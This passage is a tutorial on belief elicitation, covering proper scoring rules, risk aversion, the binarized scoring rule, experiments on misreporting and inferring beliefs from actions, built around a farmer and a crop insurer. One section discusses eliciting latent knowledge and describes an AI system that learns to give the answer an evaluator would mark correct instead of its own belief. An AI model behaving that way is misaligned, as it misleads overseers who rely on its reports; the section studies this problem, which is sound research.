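# Learning what an agent believes: proper scoring rules and inference from actions

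## What does an elicitor need to control?

Belief elicitation means finding out what probability a person or other decision-maker assigns to an unknown fact. For example, an investor might ask an analyst how likely a project is to succeed. *A Penny for Your Thoughts* (Schlag, Tremewan and van der Weele, 2014), a survey of elicitation methods, traces economists' practice of paying people to report their beliefs to the philosopher Frank Ramsey, who proposed in 1926 to measure belief by offering people bets at varying odds. Statisticians and economists later developed proper scoring rules, which are payment formulas under which an agent expects to earn the most by reporting honestly.

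Proper scoring rules require an elicitor who can ask the question, promise a reward and later observe the outcome. Many people who want to learn what someone believes cannot do all of this. A researcher with ten years of court records, for example, has only what the judges did, and cannot go back and ask them what they expected of each defendant or pay them to answer honestly.

### The farmer and the insurer

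Suppose a crop insurer, the elicitor, wants to know how likely a farmer, the agent, thinks rain is tomorrow. The state is the unknown fact at issue, here tomorrow's weather, which is either rain or dry. The farmer's belief is the probability the farmer gives to each value, say 0.3 to rain and 0.7 to dry. The farmer reached this belief by revising an earlier opinion in response to signals, which are pieces of private evidence such as a falling barometer. If the insurer asks for the probability of rain, the number the farmer names is a report, and it may not equal the belief.

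The insurer wants to learn what the farmer believes, which may be wrong. A farmer who misreads the barometer and says 0.3 because he believes it has reported honestly, even if any meteorologist would have said 0.8. Elicitation aims at this kind of honesty, which is separate from accuracy.

The farmer must also decide whether to harvest the ripe crop today or wait a day. Harvesting today earns 60 whatever the weather. Waiting earns more if it stays dry and nothing if it rains.

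| | Dry tomorrow | Rain tomorrow |
|---|---|---|
| Harvest today | 60 | 60 |
| Wait | 100 | 0 |

Pęski and Stewart (2025), in *Nondistortionary belief elicitation*, define a decision problem by exactly these ingredients: a set of states, a set of actions, and a utility function giving the agent's payoff from each action in each state. Utility is a number for how much the agent values an outcome. To begin with, the farmer values money at face value, so that 100 is worth exactly twice as much as 50, in wet weather as in dry. If p(θ) is the probability the agent gives to state θ, and u(a, θ) the utility of action a in that state, then the expected utility of the action is

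$$\sum_\theta p(\theta)\,u(a,\theta).$$

The farmer's expected utility from waiting is 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 0 = 70, while harvesting gives a certain utility of 60, so the farmer waits.

Other beliefs would have led the farmer to the same choice. *Revealed Information* (Doval, Eilat and colleagues, 2024) assigns to each action the set of beliefs at which no other action does better, which we can call the action's belief region. The region for waiting contains the farmer's belief of 0.3 and every other belief on the same side of some threshold. An insurer who sees the crop still standing in the evening learns that the farmer's belief lies in this region, but not its exact value.

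Real growers face decisions like this. In *By the Numbers*, Barosh (2025) writes that rain forecasts are crucial to timing grape harvests for raisins, and cites 1960s research that valued such forecasts at about $20 million to raisin growers, in 1963 money. In *Analysing the economic value of meteorological information*, a farmer must decide in each of two periods whether to protect a crop before knowing if severe weather is coming.

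### Asking, paying and checking

An elicitor may be able to ask the agent for a report, to set a reward that depends on what the agent says or does, and to check the state afterwards. Liu and Saona (2026), in *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents*, describe a setting in which the elicitor has all three powers. An investor wants to know whether a project will succeed, and an analyst can find out more by doing costly research. Events run in this order:

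1. The investor announces a rule that fixes the payment for every possible report in every possible state.
2. The analyst decides whether to pay for the research. If so, the analyst privately observes a signal and updates the belief; if not, the old belief stays.
3. The analyst reports a probability of success, and is free to report any number at all.
4. The project succeeds or fails, both parties see which, and the investor pays according to the rule.

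The investor has to commit to the rule before hearing the forecast. If the investor could change it afterward, the analyst would have no firm reason to prefer one report to another.

*Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2022) states that, to read beliefs off choices, every possible belief needs its own choice that is uniquely best for an agent who holds that belief. The farmer's menu of choices lacks this property because it has only two actions for a continuum of beliefs. An elicitor who controls the rewards can try to build a menu that has it. The elicitor must also know something about the agent's objective, because a menu that separates beliefs for an agent who cares only about average earnings may not do so for one who dislikes risk.

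The power to check the state is the easiest to forget, and payment is of little use without it. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2024) collects situations in which the elicitor lacks this power. Only the patients in a drug trial know which side effects they felt. A policy-maker who follows one piece of expert advice seldom learns what the rejected policy would have done, and the outcome of a long-range forecast may not be known until everyone involved has died. By contrast, a manager who asks an employee for the probability that the firm will go bankrupt next quarter will find out whether it did. But a bankrupt firm pays no rewards, so an employee who expects payment after the quarter does best to answer zero whatever the true risk.

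A scoring rule can still reward honest reporting if the elicitor verifies the answer only with some probability. Lehmann gives the example of forecasts about whether ten scientific studies will replicate, when there may be money to rerun only one. The forecaster must not know in advance which study that will be.

*Elicitability* (Azrieli, Chambers and colleagues, 2023) works out what an elicitor can learn about an agent's beliefs using data that are only correlated with the state. In one example, a regulator wants to know a drug company's belief about the share of the population in whom a new drug works. The regulator never observes that share, but can test the drug on individual patients. With one patient, the regulator can reward the company for honestly reporting its average estimate. With two, it can also elicit the variance, which measures how unsure the company is. No finite number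 of patients is enough to elicit the median or the single most likely value.

An elicitor who can't check reports against the truth can pay several agents according to how their reports compare with each other. Lehmann reviews more than 25 such schemes and finds the evidence that they work sparse and weak, mainly because respondents have trouble understanding them. Lehmann judges bets and scoring rules to be better when the truth can be checked.

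None of this is a problem for the crop insurer, because everybody will know by tomorrow night whether it rained. The farmer also can't affect the rain, which fits Schlag and colleagues' explicit assumption that the state must not depend on the report. Pęski and Stewart mention a builder who asks a contractor how likely the job is to finish by a given date. The builder can be less sure that this assumption holds, since a contractor can always slow down.

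### Four ways to get at a belief

With checking granted, the powers to ask and to set rewards give four cases.

| | The insurer sets a reward | The insurer sets no reward |
|---|---|---|
| **The insurer asks for a report** | Scoring rule: the farmer names a probability of rain and receives a payment that depends on the number and the weather | Survey: the insurer telephones and asks |
| **The insurer asks for no report** | Offered bet: the insurer puts a ticket on rain up for sale and notes whether the farmer buys | Inference from actions: the insurer looks over the fence |

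The investor asks the analyst a question and pays for the answer. The crop insurer could do the same by promising the farmer a sum that depends on the probability the farmer states and on the weather, using a formula that makes 0.3 the farmer's best answer.

An elicitor can pay an agent without asking for a probability, and infer the agent's belief from its choices. For example, the insurer can offer the farmer a ticket that pays 100 if it rains. If the farmer believes the probability of rain is 0.3 and cares only about average earnings, the ticket is worth 30 to the farmer. The farmer buys at a price of 25 and declines at 35, so the insurer can conclude that the belief lies between 0.25 and 0.35. Offering the ticket at more prices would narrow the range. But a farmer who is waiting to harvest stands to lose the crop if it rains, so the ticket also works as insurance, and a cautious farmer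 might pay more than 30 for it without thinking rain any likelier.

Bets and reports are more alike than the table suggests. In a method that Schlag and colleagues credit to the statistician Bruno de Finetti, the elicitor asks for the highest price the agent would pay for such a ticket, then draws a price at random and sells the ticket if the drawn price is lower. Naming a price of 30 for a ticket that pays 100 is equivalent to reporting a probability of 0.3. Conversely, Liu and Saona show that an elicitor can implement their best scoring rule as a menu of bets from which the agent picks one. In both cases, the agent's choice is informative because the elicitor designed the options.

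Ordinary surveys ask people questions without paying them for good answers. Economists long distrusted such surveys and preferred to work from what people do. Manski (2004), in *Measuring Expectations*, recounts that from the early 1990s economists increasingly asked survey respondents for probabilities, such as the probability of losing their job or becoming the victim of a crime. Schlag and colleagues note that household surveys typically cannot pay for good answers because nobody can verify the answers on the spot. Other researchers could pay but decide against it. Canen and Chakraborty (2022), in *Choosing The Best Incentives for Belief Elicitation*, discuss studies of political protest whose designers feared that payment would undermine a code of honour about answering truthfully or seem very odd to a campaign's supporters.

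Without a payment rule, even an honest answer can be ambiguous. A respondent asked what share of a group will turn up at a protest might give the most likely share, the median, or the average of all possible shares weighted by their probability, and nothing makes one of these the right answer. In an illustrative belief that Canen and Chakraborty fit to data from a Hong Kong protest study, the most likely share is about 14 per cent, while the average is about 27 per cent. This problem doesn't arise for the farmer, because with only two states a single probability describes the whole belief.

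Academic fields disagree about whether asking an unpaid question counts as elicitation. Jessica Hullman reports in *Elicitation from different perspectives* that many theorists in economics and computer science treat the incentive as part of the definition, so a researcher who offers none should preferably say "solicit". Behavioural researchers tend to reply that changing the incentives seldom changes their results much. With some agents, offering an incentive is hardly an option. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) can ask a language model as many questions as they like, but they point out in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* that it is difficult to reward a model credibly or to justify any particular assumption about what it values.

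In the remaining case, the elicitor can neither question nor pay the agent and must infer its beliefs from its actions. Doval and colleagues give the example of an analyst studying a judge's bail decisions. The analyst sees how often the judge grants bail, but not how often the judge grants it to defendants who would go on to reoffend, and wants to know which beliefs about reoffending could explain the decisions. Rambachan (2021), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, notes that researchers also study doctors and managers this way, and describes two difficulties. A judge may notice something in the courtroom that isn't recorded in the data, and researchers don't know how the judge weighs the drawbacks of keeping a defendant in jail.

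A crop insurer who only watches what the farmer does has one advantage over an insurer who offers the farmer a ticket that pays out depending on the weather. The farmer's harvest already depends on the weather, so the farmer has stakes that are probably larger than any the insurer would offer, and the insurer doesn't have to verify the outcome or pay anyone. But the insurer did not choose those stakes and may not know what they are.

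The insurer must make assumptions in place of the powers it lacks. It must assume that it knows what the farmer wants, for example that the payoffs really are 60, 100 and 0, and that no harvesting crew is already on its way that must be paid regardless. It must also assume something about how the farmer chooses. The arithmetic above has the farmer compare expected utilities, but an actual farmer might follow habit or copy the farm next door. Canen and Chakraborty point out that anyone who imputes beliefs from actions has to presuppose how beliefs affect actions, which is often what the researcher set out to discover. The farmer may also want to influence what the insurer infers. *Belief Elicitation from Agents with Competing Incentives* (Wüthrich, York and Parkes, 2023) studies agents with an interest in the decision that their report will inform, such as a climate scientist with ties to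 construction companies who overstates the risk of extreme weather to encourage spending on flood barriers. Actions can be distorted for the same reason. A farmer who suspects that next year's premium depends on the harvest date may consider the premium as well as the rain when choosing the day.

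## How do proper scoring rules make honesty pay?

A crop insurer who pays a farmer for forecasting rain can reward misreporting if the payment is the probability the farmer gave to the weather that arrives. Measured in hundreds of dollars, a report of 0.3 then earns 0.3 if it rains and 0.7 if it stays dry. A farmer who believes the probability of rain is 0.3 expects to earn 0.3r + 0.7(1 − r) = 0.7 − 0.4r from a report of r, which is largest when r is zero. The farmer averages 0.58 by reporting honestly and 0.70 by ruling out rain. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call this formula the linear score and show that it also fails for continuous quantities such as temperature.

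### Paying by squared error

The insurer can repair the formula by basing the payment on the squared error of the report. Let x be 1 if it rains and 0 if it stays dry, and let the payment be

$$S(r,x)=1-(r-x)^2.$$

A report of 0.3 now earns 1 − 0.7² = 0.51 if it rains and 1 − 0.3² = 0.91 if it stays dry. If the farmer believes the chance of rain is 0.3, reporting 0.3 therefore earns 0.3 × 0.51 + 0.7 × 0.91 = 0.79 in expectation, more than any other report.

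| Report | Payment if rain | Payment if dry | Expected payment at belief 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.70 |
| 0.2 | 0.36 | 0.96 | 0.78 |
| 0.3 | 0.51 | 0.91 | 0.79 |
| 0.4 | 0.64 | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.30 |

The same holds at every belief. If the farmer believes that the probability of rain is p, the expected payment from a report of r is

$$p\,[1-(1-r)^2]+(1-p)\,[1-r^2]\;=\;1-p+2pr-r^2\;=\;1-p(1-p)-(r-p)^2.$$

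The report r appears only in the last term, so the farmer loses exactly (r − p)² by reporting r instead of p. This loss is zero for an honest report and positive for any other, but it is small for small lies. If the report differs from p by ten percentage points, the farmer loses 0.01.

In general, a rule S is proper if, for every belief p and every report r,

$$p\,S(p,1)+(1-p)\,S(p,0)\;\ge\;p\,S(r,1)+(1-p)\,S(r,0).$$

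A scoring rule is strictly proper if the farmer's expected payment is highest only when the report r equals the belief p. The quadratic rule is strictly proper. If the insurer instead pays 1 when the farmer correctly predicts which weather is more likely to occur, and nothing otherwise, an honest report still maximizes the expected payment, so the rule is proper. But it is not strictly proper, because a farmer with a belief of 0.3 expects 0.7 from every report below one half and has no reason to report 0.3 rather than 0.1. A flat fee is also proper but not strictly proper, since it pays the same for every report.

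In 1950, the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed grading weather forecasts by their squared error. Forecasters usually report the Brier score as an error, so lower is better. *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) notes that Gneiting and Raftery count higher scores as better, while most of the more recent literature does the opposite, so the same rule can appear with either sign.

Two years after Brier, the statistician I. J. Good proposed the logarithmic rule, which pays log r if it rains and log(1 − r) if it stays dry. The expected payment is p log r + (1 − p) log(1 − r). Its slope in r is p/r − (1 − p)/(1 − r), which is zero only at r = p, so this rule is strictly proper too. Gneiting and Raftery trace the general idea of properness back at least to Good's paper, but the word apparently came from Winkler and Murphy in 1968.

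The two rules penalize misreporting differently. Under the quadratic rule, a farmer who believes the chance of rain is 0.3 but reports 0.2 expects to lose as much as one who believes it is 0.1 but reports zero. Under the logarithmic rule, the first farmer expects to lose about 0.03, while the second expects to lose an infinite amount, because log 0 is minus infinity and the farmer thinks rain is possible. An insurer who can't collect unlimited fines can therefore use the logarithmic rule only by restricting the reports. The rule is still attractive when there are many possible outcomes, because the payment depends only on the probability that the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred. Bernardo showed in 1979 that, for forecasts of continuous quantities and under some regularity conditions, essentially no other proper rule has this feature.

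The insurer can multiply a proper rule by a positive constant or add a fixed fee without changing the farmer's best report. Other adjustments can reward misreporting. Meteorologists often convert average scores into "skill scores", which measure the improvement over a reference forecast such as the historical frequency of rain. Gneiting and Raftery warn that skill scores are generally improper even when the underlying rule is proper. Murphy showed in 1973 that, for skill scores based on the Brier score, the gain from misreporting becomes negligible as the number of independent forecasts grows.

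### Savage's convex curve

The quadratic and logarithmic rules belong to a large family whose members can all be drawn in a simple way. For a fixed report r, the expected payment is q S(r,1) + (1 − q) S(r,0), a straight line in the belief q. The line's height is the payment if it stays dry at q = 0 and the payment if it rains at q = 1. For a report of 0.3 under the quadratic rule, the line falls from 0.91 to 0.51.

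Each possible report has its own line. A farmer with belief q picks the report whose line is highest at q. The rule is proper if the honest report's line is the highest at every belief.

Let G(q) be the height of the highest line at q, which under a proper rule is what an honest farmer expects to earn. The highest of a set of straight lines always traces a convex curve, one that bends upward like a bowl. Frongillo and Kash (2012), in *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis*, use this observation to treat scoring rules and mechanisms such as auctions in a single theory. The line for report r touches the curve at r and never rises above it, so it is the tangent to the curve at r. Reading off the tangent's height at x = 0 or x = 1 gives the payment:

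$$S(r,x)=G(r)+G'(r)(x-r).$$

Conversely, any convex curve G over the beliefs from 0 to 1 gives a proper scoring rule. For each report, the rule uses the tangent to G at that point and pays the tangent's height at 1 if the event happens and at 0 if it doesn't. Tangents to a convex curve never rise above it, so no report can earn a farmer with belief q more than G(q) on average, and the honest report earns exactly that. If the curve has no straight stretches, each tangent touches it at only one point, so the rule is strictly proper. At a corner, any line that touches the curve there and never rises above it can serve as the tangent.

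For the quadratic rule, an honest farmer expects G(p) = 1 − p(1 − p), whose slope is G′(p) = 2p − 1. Putting these into the formula gives

$$S(r,1)=1-r+r^2+(2r-1)(1-r)=2r-r^2=1-(1-r)^2,$$
$$S(r,0)=1-r+r^2-(2r-1)r=1-r^2,$$

which are the payments that the insurer started with.

John McCarthy connected proper rules with convex functions in 1956, and the statistician Leonard Savage worked out the representation for a finite number of states in 1971. Savage also showed that, with two states, if misreporting 0.3 as 0.5 lowers the expected score as much as misreporting 0.5 as 0.3, and likewise for every other pair, then the loss must be proportional to the squared difference between belief and report. In 2007, Gneiting and Raftery gave a rigorous version of Savage's result and extended it to beliefs about any kind of quantity. For example, an insurer can elicit a full belief about tomorrow's rainfall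 in millimetres by applying the quadratic rule to the probability of exceeding each possible threshold and adding up the results.

The curve also shows how much a forecaster gains by learning more. Suppose the farmer can consult a barometer that is equally likely to move the belief from 0.3 to 0.1 or to 0.5. Under the quadratic rule, the farmer then expects 0.83, the average of G(0.1) = 0.91 and G(0.5) = 0.75, instead of 0.79. The farmer will consult the barometer if it costs less than the difference, 0.04.

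Liu and Saona point out that a proper rule may pay too little to make research worthwhile, and that proper rules differ greatly in how much they reward it. In their example, an analyst starts with a belief of one half that a project will succeed, and research would move the belief to three quarters or one quarter. If the investor pays 1 for naming the likelier outcome correctly, research raises the analyst's expected payment from 0.5 to 0.75. Under the quadratic rule, it raises the expected payment only from 0.75 to 0.8125, a quarter as much. When payments must stay within fixed bounds and the agent cares only about average earnings, the strongest incentive to learn comes from a rule whose expected payment, plotted against the agent's belief, forms a V with its corner at the starting belief. Because the sides of the V are straight, all reports on the same side of the corner earn the same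 payment, so the rule is not strictly proper. An investor who also wants the exact belief can mix in a small share of the quadratic rule, which slightly weakens the incentive to learn.

### What the proof uses

The proof that honesty pays is short, but it needs all of the following.

- The insurer's three powers: to ask for a report, to fix the payment schedule in advance and to check afterwards whether it rained.
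- No other stake. Suppose that the insurer also raises the farmer's premium by 0.2r. The farmer now maximises −(r − p)² − 0.2r and reports p − 0.1, or 0.2 instead of 0.3. The insurer could correct for this if it knew the size of the stake. The scoring payment must also leave the farmer's other decisions, such as when to harvest, undisturbed.
- Utility that is linear in the payment. The proof compares average payments, so an extra dollar must be worth the same to the farmer however much he has already earned, and the same in wet weather as in dry.
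- An agent who understands the rule, or at least believes the insurer's assurance that honesty pays best.

Economists have worked hardest on the last two conditions, because an elicitor can meet all the others and still be paying people who dislike risk or misjudge the formula.

### Agents who dislike risk

Under the quadratic rule, an honest farmer who believes the chance of rain is 0.3 earns 0.91 if it stays dry and 0.51 if it rains. A report of 0.5 earns 0.75 either way. A cautious farmer may therefore move the report towards 0.5, accepting a slightly lower average payoff to narrow the gap between the two outcomes.

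Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller (2012), in *Proper Scoring Rules and Risk Aversion*, prove that this happens under every smooth, strictly proper rule that treats the two states alike. A risk-averse agent who maximises expected utility reports a number between the true belief and one half, and a more risk-averse agent reports a number closer to one half. Only agents who are certain, or who think the two states equally likely, report honestly. For one case they give an exact formula. If the rule pays a + b log r for the probability r given to the state that occurs, and the agent's utility from an amount z is −e^(−αz), where a larger α means more dislike of risk, then the agent reports

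$$r=\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^{1/(1+\alpha b)}}.$$

A farmer who believes the probability is 0.3 reports about 0.40 when αb is 1 and about 0.45 when αb is 3. The insurer can reduce the distortion by lowering b, but this gives the farmer less reason to think about the question. Scaling the payments up or down does not change the report if the agent has constant relative risk aversion, which means that doubling all the sums at stake leaves the agent's choices between gambles unchanged.

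With more than two states, risk aversion can push a reported probability past the equal share, not just towards it. Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller describe an agent who gives three outcomes the probabilities 0.3, 0.05 and 0.65 but reports about 0.35 for the first, which is above one third. Risk aversion compresses the ratios between the probabilities, and the outcome with probability 0.05 gains so much that the other two reports have to be interpreted relative to it. An elicitor who takes such reports at face value can reject a project when the forecaster is optimistic and accept it when the forecaster is more pessimistic. This cannot happen with two states, where a higher belief always produces a higher report.

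If the elicitor knows the agent's utility function, they can choose payments whose utilities, rather than money amounts, form a proper rule. Liu and Saona work this out for agents with utility −e^(−θz), where θ corresponds to α above. They show that a rule s is proper for such an agent exactly when the transformed payments e^(−θs) are the tangents of a positive concave curve, one that bends downward. The curve is concave, instead of convex as in Savage's picture, because the agent wants the transformed payment to be as small as possible.

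To see it at work, take θ = log 2 ≈ 0.69 and the concave curve G(r) = ½ + ½r(1 − r). The resulting payment is

$$s(r,x)=1-\log_2\!\left[1+(r-x)^2\right],$$

which runs from 1 for a perfect forecast to 0 for a completely wrong one. The agent's expected utility from this payment depends on the report only through the expected squared error, so honesty is best. Offered the ordinary quadratic rule instead, the same farmer would report about 0.35 for a belief of 0.3.

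The correction works only if the elicitor knows θ. Liu and Saona also find which rules are proper for every positive θ at once. Apart from some freedom in how it treats reports of complete certainty, such a rule either ignores the report or pays one fixed amount if the state the agent called more likely occurs and a smaller fixed amount if it does not. An insurer who knows nothing about the farmer's attitude to risk and pays definite sums of money can therefore learn only whether the farmer thinks rain is more likely than not.

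Paying in chances of winning a prize gets around this limit. The insurer sets a single prize and draws a random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The farmer wins the prize if the squared error (r − x)² is below the draw, which happens with probability 1 − (r − x)². The quadratic rule now sets the farmer's chance of winning, so a farmer with a belief of 0.3 wins with probability 0.79 by being honest and 0.75 by reporting one half. With only two possible outcomes, winning and not winning, expected utility is

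$$u(0)+\Pr(\text{win})\,[u(\text{prize})-u(0)],$$

and anyone who prefers the prize to nothing does best to make the chance of winning as large as possible, whatever the shape of u. The method still fails if the prize is worth more to the farmer in one kind of weather than in the other.

Hossain and Okui developed this method in 2013 in *The Binarized Scoring Rule*, where they also showed that it can work for people who do not maximise expected utility, as long as they want the best overall chance of winning. In early experiments, it produced more accurate reports than quadratic payments in money, and it quickly became experimental economists' preferred method.

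### What happens when people see the incentives

Danz and colleagues tested whether the binarized rule gets real people to report their beliefs honestly. Researchers normally can't know what a participant truly believes, so Danz and colleagues gave participants the probability they would first be asked to report. Students at the University of Pittsburgh saw a red urn and a blue urn and learned the probability, for example 8 in 10, that the computer had selected the red one. In each of ten rounds, they first stated the probability of red, then made two more guesses after draws of coloured balls from the selected urn. An honest first answer repeated the number on the screen. The prize was $8, and everyone learned that accurate reporting would give them the best chance of winning it.

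Groups of about 60 participants differed in what else they learned about the payment rule. The researchers counted a first answer as a false report if it differed from the stated probability.

| What participants learned, besides the assurance that honesty pays best | False reports | False reports when the stated probability was not 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| The exact chances of winning for any report they considered | 41.5% | 52.8% |
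| The same, with a calculator for the overall chance | 32.5% | 39.8% |
| A verbal description of how the prize draw works | 24.5% | 27.8% |
| Nothing more | 21.7% | 20.3% |

Participants who saw the exact chances gave nearly twice as many false reports as those who were told only that honesty was best. Their false reports were off by almost 17 percentage points on average and leaned towards one half. Only 15 per cent of these participants reported the stated probability in all ten rounds, compared with 50 per cent of those who saw no numbers. Another group began without numbers but saw after each round what chance of winning they had earned. The share of false reports in this group rose from 21.7 per cent in the first two rounds to 34.2 per cent in the last two.

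The payment schedule shows why a report near the middle is tempting. A participant who knows that red has probability 0.8 and reports 0.8 has a 96 per cent chance of winning if the urn is red and a 36 per cent chance if it is blue. Reporting 0.7 changes these to 91 and 51 per cent. The participant seems to give up 5 percentage points to gain 15, and has to weight the two by their probabilities to see that the overall chance of winning falls from 84 to 83 per cent. Even someone who does this calculation loses only one percentage point by reporting 0.7 anyway. In the exit survey, some participants said they had stayed near one half because it guaranteed a 75 per cent chance of winning whichever colour the urn was.

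Danz and colleagues estimate that 38 per cent of the false reports at stated probabilities other than 0.5 came from the task, for example confusion about the question. They attribute roughly 25 per cent to difficulty in combining the two chances, which the calculator reduced, and the remaining 37 per cent to other features of the incentives. Participants' measured attitudes to risk did not predict who misreported. The researchers also dropped the belief question and asked people to pick a pair from the same menu of paired chances, with a known probability of red. A large majority did not pick the pair with the best overall chance. *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"* reanalyses the original data and confirms that reports were pulled towards the centre.

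A similar bias appeared when people had to form their own beliefs rather than repeat a number from a screen. Danz and colleagues repeated an experiment by Niederle and Vesterlund on why men enter competitions more often than women. Participants added numbers, chose whether to be paid by a tournament, and stated the probability that they had come first in their group. When participants saw no payment schedule, men stated probabilities 15 points higher than women with similar performance did, and this difference in confidence helped explain who entered the tournament. When participants saw the schedule, the gap shrank to a statistically insignificant 4 points. A researcher with only the second set of reports would have concluded that confidence did not help explain why men entered more often.

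The quadratic rule paid in money did no better on this test. At probabilities other than 0.5, 39.2 per cent of reports were false with the schedule and 25.6 per cent without it. Danz and colleagues do not recommend giving up incentives, because earlier experiments had found that proper rules elicit better reports than improper ones, and that improper ones elicit better reports than no payment. Of the versions they tried, a short verbal description of the draw produced reports nearly as accurate as saying nothing about it, without keeping the procedure secret. But participants who report honestly because a researcher has told them to are trusting the researcher that honesty pays, and the mathematics matters mainly because it makes that claim true.

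### What no payment can elicit

Payments cannot elicit some features of a belief, even from an agent who cares only about average earnings and fully understands the payment schedule. Azrieli and colleagues prove that an elicitor can reward honesty about a feature only if it can be determined from the probabilities the agent assigns to the data the elicitor will see. In the drug company example, suppose the regulator will test the drug on one patient. One company is certain that the drug works in half the population. Another thinks it equally likely that the drug works in everybody or in nobody. Both think the test has a one-half chance of success, so both expect the same payment from any given report, and no payment schedule can give them a reason to answer differently. Testing two patients is enough to separate the companies, because the first assigns a probability of one quarter to two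 successes and the second assigns one half.

Testing more patients lets the regulator learn more of the company's belief about the success rate, but never all of it. With n patients, the regulator can elicit the company's averages of the success rate, its square, and so on up to its nth power. Two beliefs can agree on all of these averages and still have different medians, so no finite number of patients is enough to elicit the median.

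How much data the elicitor needs depends on how the data relate to the unknown quantity. In a statistical problem from the Second World War, an analyst has a belief about how many tanks an enemy has built, and the tanks have serial numbers starting from 1. Azrieli and colleagues show that a payment based on the serial number of a single randomly captured tank can elicit the analyst's entire belief about the total. The payment only needs data whose probabilities differ from one belief to another, so one serial number is enough, even though it would give a poor estimate of the total.

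Some summaries of a belief cannot be elicited on their own, even when the elicitor will observe the state perfectly. Suppose the insurer asks for the variance of the farmer's belief about tomorrow's rainfall, as a measure of uncertainty. A farmer who is sure of 0 millimetres should answer zero, and so should a farmer who is sure of 10. But then zero is also a best answer for a farmer who thinks 0 and 10 millimetres equally likely, even though the variance of that belief is 25, because this farmer's expected payment for any answer is the average of the other two farmers' payments. The insurer can instead elicit the average rainfall and the average of its square, and calculate the variance from them. Frongillo and Kash prove a similar impossibility for the smallest interval that contains a given share of the probability. An elicitor who wants such an interval has to ask for more of the belief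 and calculate the interval from that.

### Rewarding a system whose goals are still forming

A scoring rule takes the agent's preferences as given. The farmer already wants money and will keep wanting it, so the insurer only has to arrange the payments. When developers reward an AI system during training, however, the rewards help determine what the system will aim at. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) studies how developers might train a system to report its beliefs honestly, including beliefs about facts that the developers cannot check. Christiano, Cotra and Xu posed this problem in 2021.

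One of their examples is a system that answers questions about the weather from station reports of temperature, rainfall and wind. The developers can check its answers about those measurements, but not about whether the sun was shining, which nobody recorded. Two different systems could earn full marks in training. One gives the answer it considers most probable. The other gives the answer it predicts the evaluator would mark as correct. As long as the evaluator makes no mistakes, the two systems give the same answers and collect the same rewards. Their answers differ on questions that the evaluator would get wrong.

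Friedl and colleagues prove that correct feedback cannot rule out the second system, which imitates the evaluator. Their theorem assumes that the evaluator is always right in training but would err in some situation outside it, and that the training method has no preference among systems that perform optimally in training. The result is worse if the evaluator also makes mistakes in training that a system can learn to predict, because then every system that performs optimally gives the evaluator's answer instead of its own.

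The insurer has a related problem with questions it cannot check, but it knows what the farmer wants and can work out when the farmer will no longer benefit from honesty. Developers may verify every answer in training and still not know which of the two goals their system has acquired. The theorem shows that the bad outcome is possible but not how likely it is, and it covers only methods that judge a system by its behaviour. Friedl and colleagues suggest that developers might also base their feedback on what they learn about the system's internal workings.

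## What does one action reveal when payoffs are known?

Inference from actions is easiest when the elicitor knows the agent's payoffs and the agent simply picks whatever earns the most on average. Let p be the farmer's probability of rain. Waiting earns 100(1 − p) on average and harvesting today earns 60, so the farmer waits when

$$100(1-p)\ge 60,\qquad\text{that is, when } p\le 0.4.$$

One action narrows the agent's belief to a range but doesn't give its exact value. An insurer who sees the crop still standing can conclude that the farmer's belief lies between 0 and 0.4, whereas a harvest would have put it between 0.4 and 1.

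Waiting earns the farmer 40 more than harvesting if the weather stays dry and 60 less if it rains. The threshold is the gain divided by the sum of the gain and the loss, 40/(40 + 60) = 0.4, so the insurer needs to know only the ratio of gain to loss. Doubling all the payoffs would not change the threshold, and neither would a subsidy that the farmer receives in dry weather whether or not the crop has been harvested. But an insurer who mistakenly thought that harvesting earned 75 would put the threshold at 0.25 and wrongly conclude from the standing crop that the farmer's belief was below 0.25.

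Whether an inequality is enough depends on the question. Suppose the insurer only wants to know whether the farmer thinks rain is more likely than not. If the farmer waits, the insurer learns that the answer is no, because waiting implies a probability of rain of at most 0.4, which is below one half. If the farmer harvests, the insurer still can't tell, because the farmer's probability could be 0.45 or 0.9.

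If an insurer needs a single number for the farmer's belief, the right average depends on what the insurer assumed before seeing the farmer wait. If every belief from 0 to 1 had seemed equally likely, the average would be 0.2, the middle of the range. If the insurer had instead known that the belief was between 0.3 and 0.5, with every value equally likely, the average would be 0.35.

The threshold is also less sharp in practice, because a wrong choice near it loses little. A farmer who believes the chance of rain is 0.41 but waits gives up only 1 from an expected payoff of 60. The wrong choice lowers the expected payoff by 100 times the distance between the belief and the threshold. If the insurer assumes only that the farmer comes within 5 of the best average payoff, then waiting shows that the belief is at most 0.45.

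### Every decision problem is a scoring rule

The highest average payoff that the farmer can achieve with a belief of p is

$$G(p)=\max\big(60,\;100(1-p)\big).$$

Its graph falls in a straight line from 100 at p = 0 to 60 at p = 0.4 and is flat from there on. It is the higher of two straight lines, so it is convex, and by Savage's representation any convex curve over beliefs gives a proper scoring rule. To see what this one looks like, suppose the insurer asks the farmer for a probability r, carries out whichever action is best for a farmer who believes r, and lets the farmer keep the proceeds. With x equal to 1 for rain and 0 for dry, the payment is

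$$S(r,x)=\begin{cases}100(1-x) & \text{if } r\le 0.4,\\ 60 & \text{if } r>0.4.\end{cases}$$

A farmer who believes the probability is 0.3 and reports it gets the action the farmer would have chosen anyway, worth 70 on average. Reporting 0.6 would lead the insurer to harvest, which is worth 60. The farmer can't do better by misleading an insurer who acts on the farmer's behalf.

This works for any decision problem. Dawid (2007), in *The geometry of proper scoring rules*, starts from a set of outcomes, a set of actions and a loss for each combination, and constructs a proper scoring rule from these alone. Dawid and Musio (2014), in *Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules*, give a proof that takes one line. In terms of payoffs instead of losses, let a(q) be the best action for an agent with belief q, and let a report of q earn the payoff from that action, S(q, x) = u(a(q), x). Then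 an agent who believes p expects

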